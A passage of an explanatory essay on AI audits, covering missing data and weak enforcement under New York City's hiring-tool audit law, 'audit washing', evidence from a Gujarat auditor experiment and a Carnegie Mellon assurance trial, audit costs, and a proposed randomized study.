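In 83 percent of the audits, data on race or sex was missing for some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, an impact ratio of 0.90, and the sex of another 200 applicants is unknown. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 180 of 600 women, for a ratio of 0.60. For audits that disclosed how much data was missing, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.80 in this worst case. If the applicants with missing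 data resembled the others in race and sex, 28 percent of the ratios would be below 0.80.

Some audits revealed almost nothing about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from many employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. In at least one case, they generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit could not show how the tool treats real people.

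### Has enforcement improved?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. The state comptroller reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

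The department's staff had not used their own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations might help show whether a tool is covered, which no published audit can do.

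The department has become more aggressive overall since Sam Levine, formerly of the FTC, became commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes increased funding and staffing and predicts more sophisticated enforcement. These changes make action under Local Law 144 more likely, but they don't show that more employers now comply or that their tools have become fairer.

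The city may also have to amend its rules because they use the race and sex categories from the annual federal workforce report, which the EEOC voted to abolish in December 2026.

### Are audits just a ritual?

Critics argue that audits can become a ritual that reassures people without giving them much information. The accounting scholar Michael Power made this argument about British institutions in *The Audit Society* (1997). A related criticism is that companies use weak audits to deflect scrutiny from regulators and customers, a practice called "audit washing".

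New York's audits give both criticisms some support. One software vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

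Defenders of audits blame these faults on a weak law, which legislators could fix with binding criteria, full publication and follow-up. New York could require an employer to explain or reduce any large disparity. It could keep every audit, including old versions, in a public register, because some employers now overwrite last year's report online. Inspectors could then recheck a random sample against the original data.

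The best evidence for this reply comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories already had to hire auditors to measure their emissions. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers had auditors assigned by lottery and paid from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

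The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It does show that a binding limit is not enough, because the ordinary audits had one too and auditors simply reported that factories met it. If New York made 0.80 a pass mark but let employers keep choosing and paying their auditors, more auditors might report scores just above it. Pollution is also easier to measure than a chatbot's mistakes, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI audits.

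### An early trial of third-party assurance

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University try out a method they call "assurance", which is broader than an audit. They see an audit as mostly checking results after release. Assurance also examines how people built the system, starts at the planning stage and aims to help them improve it.

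The assessor first identifies the system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers and users, and the people it affects. After interviewing them and collecting documents, code and data, the assessor rates each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading". In the final report, the assessor gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest grade means the assessor did not get enough access to judge the system.

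The researchers tried the method on two systems and interviewed 11 people. One system, which labelled business documents at a large private firm, had already been shut down. Managers had pushed for it partly to show that the firm was doing something with AI, and a designer said the team had been "building something that no one was asking for". The other system was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. A staff member who would use it wanted to know how it affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out.

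A test of error rates could easily have missed both problems, and finding the first one early might have saved the firm the cost of the project. But the researchers applied their own method retrospectively to existing systems and did not collect performance data or model documentation. Six outside experts were mostly positive, but they judged the method from a ten-minute presentation. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

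Kim and colleagues have shown that the method can uncover problems, but not that anyone fixes them or that users benefit. They call their evidence exploratory and warn that companies could use the method for "performative compliance". Companies also may not volunteer for it. One of the experts could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance.

### Do users suffer fewer errors?

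None of these studies followed users to see whether an audit left them better off. The number of people harmed depends on the error rate, but also on how many people use the system, how much they rely on it and how serious the remaining errors are. If the insurer cuts its assistant's error rate from 2 to 1 percent while monthly answers increase from 200,000 to 600,000, wrong answers rise from 4,000 to 6,000 a month.

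An audit can also lead a company to replace the AI system with something worse. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York City jobs. This spares its New York applicants any bias in the tools, but they may face more bias from human recruiters, whose decisions the law does not require anyone to audit. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether the law reduces discrimination, increases it or makes it harder to monitor.

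### Are audits worth their cost?

Some figures exist for what audits cost, but almost none for the harm they prevent. Suppose the insurer pays its graders $50 an hour. Grading 400 answers a week takes 1,040 hours a year and costs $52,000, or about 2 cents for each of the assistant's 2.4 million answers. If the grading and the resulting repairs reduce the error rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, customers receive 12,000 fewer wrong answers a year. The grading then costs about $4.30 per error avoided, not counting repairs.

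The cost of avoiding each error is low relative to the harm if the error concerns a deadline, but high if it concerns the phone line's closing time. That cost also depends on the assumed improvement, and would be about $43 if the error rate fell by only 0.05 percentage points. The insurer would pay for the audit while its customers received most of the benefit, so it might spend too little even when the audit was worthwhile overall.

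The incentives in New York are even weaker. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. If an employer thinks it has a 1 percent chance of paying that, its expected fine is $5,475. Publishing a low impact ratio could expose it to a much more expensive discrimination lawsuit. An employer that considers only its own costs might therefore risk the fine, unless the city makes detection much more likely.

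### What study would settle the question?

According to Kim and colleagues, a real test of their method would require researchers to assign it at random, help organisations carry out the recommendations, and compare the systems over time with others that used a different approach or none. The same design would work for audits of outputs.

For example, a regulator could recruit 210 companies that use AI customer-service assistants and randomly assign them to three groups. The first group would continue as before. The second would get an independent audit with a private report. In the third, the auditor would publish the report and return to check the repairs. Comparing the last two groups would show whether publication and follow-up make a difference. The first group could be audited a year later, so that every company would eventually get an audit.

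After a year, graders who didn't know which group a company was in would check 2,000 real answers from each. They would also ask questions the auditors had never asked, in case companies had fixed only the faults in the report. The researchers would contact a sample of customers to find out who had acted on a wrong answer and what they had lost as a result. Graders who found a dangerous error would have to tell the company at once, even if it was in the unaudited group. Warning unaudited companies would make the audits look slightly less effective than they are.

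The study's ability to detect a fall in errors depends more on the number of companies than on the number of answers graded from each. Suppose error rates average 2 percent and typically differ between companies by about 1 percentage point. With 70 companies in each group, the study would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of 0.5 points. With ten in each group, it could reliably detect only falls of about 1.3 points or more, and grading more answers from each company would barely help. At three minutes an answer and $50 an hour, grading 420,000 answers would cost about $1.05 million. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a moderately thorough audit of one frontier developer costs roughly the same.
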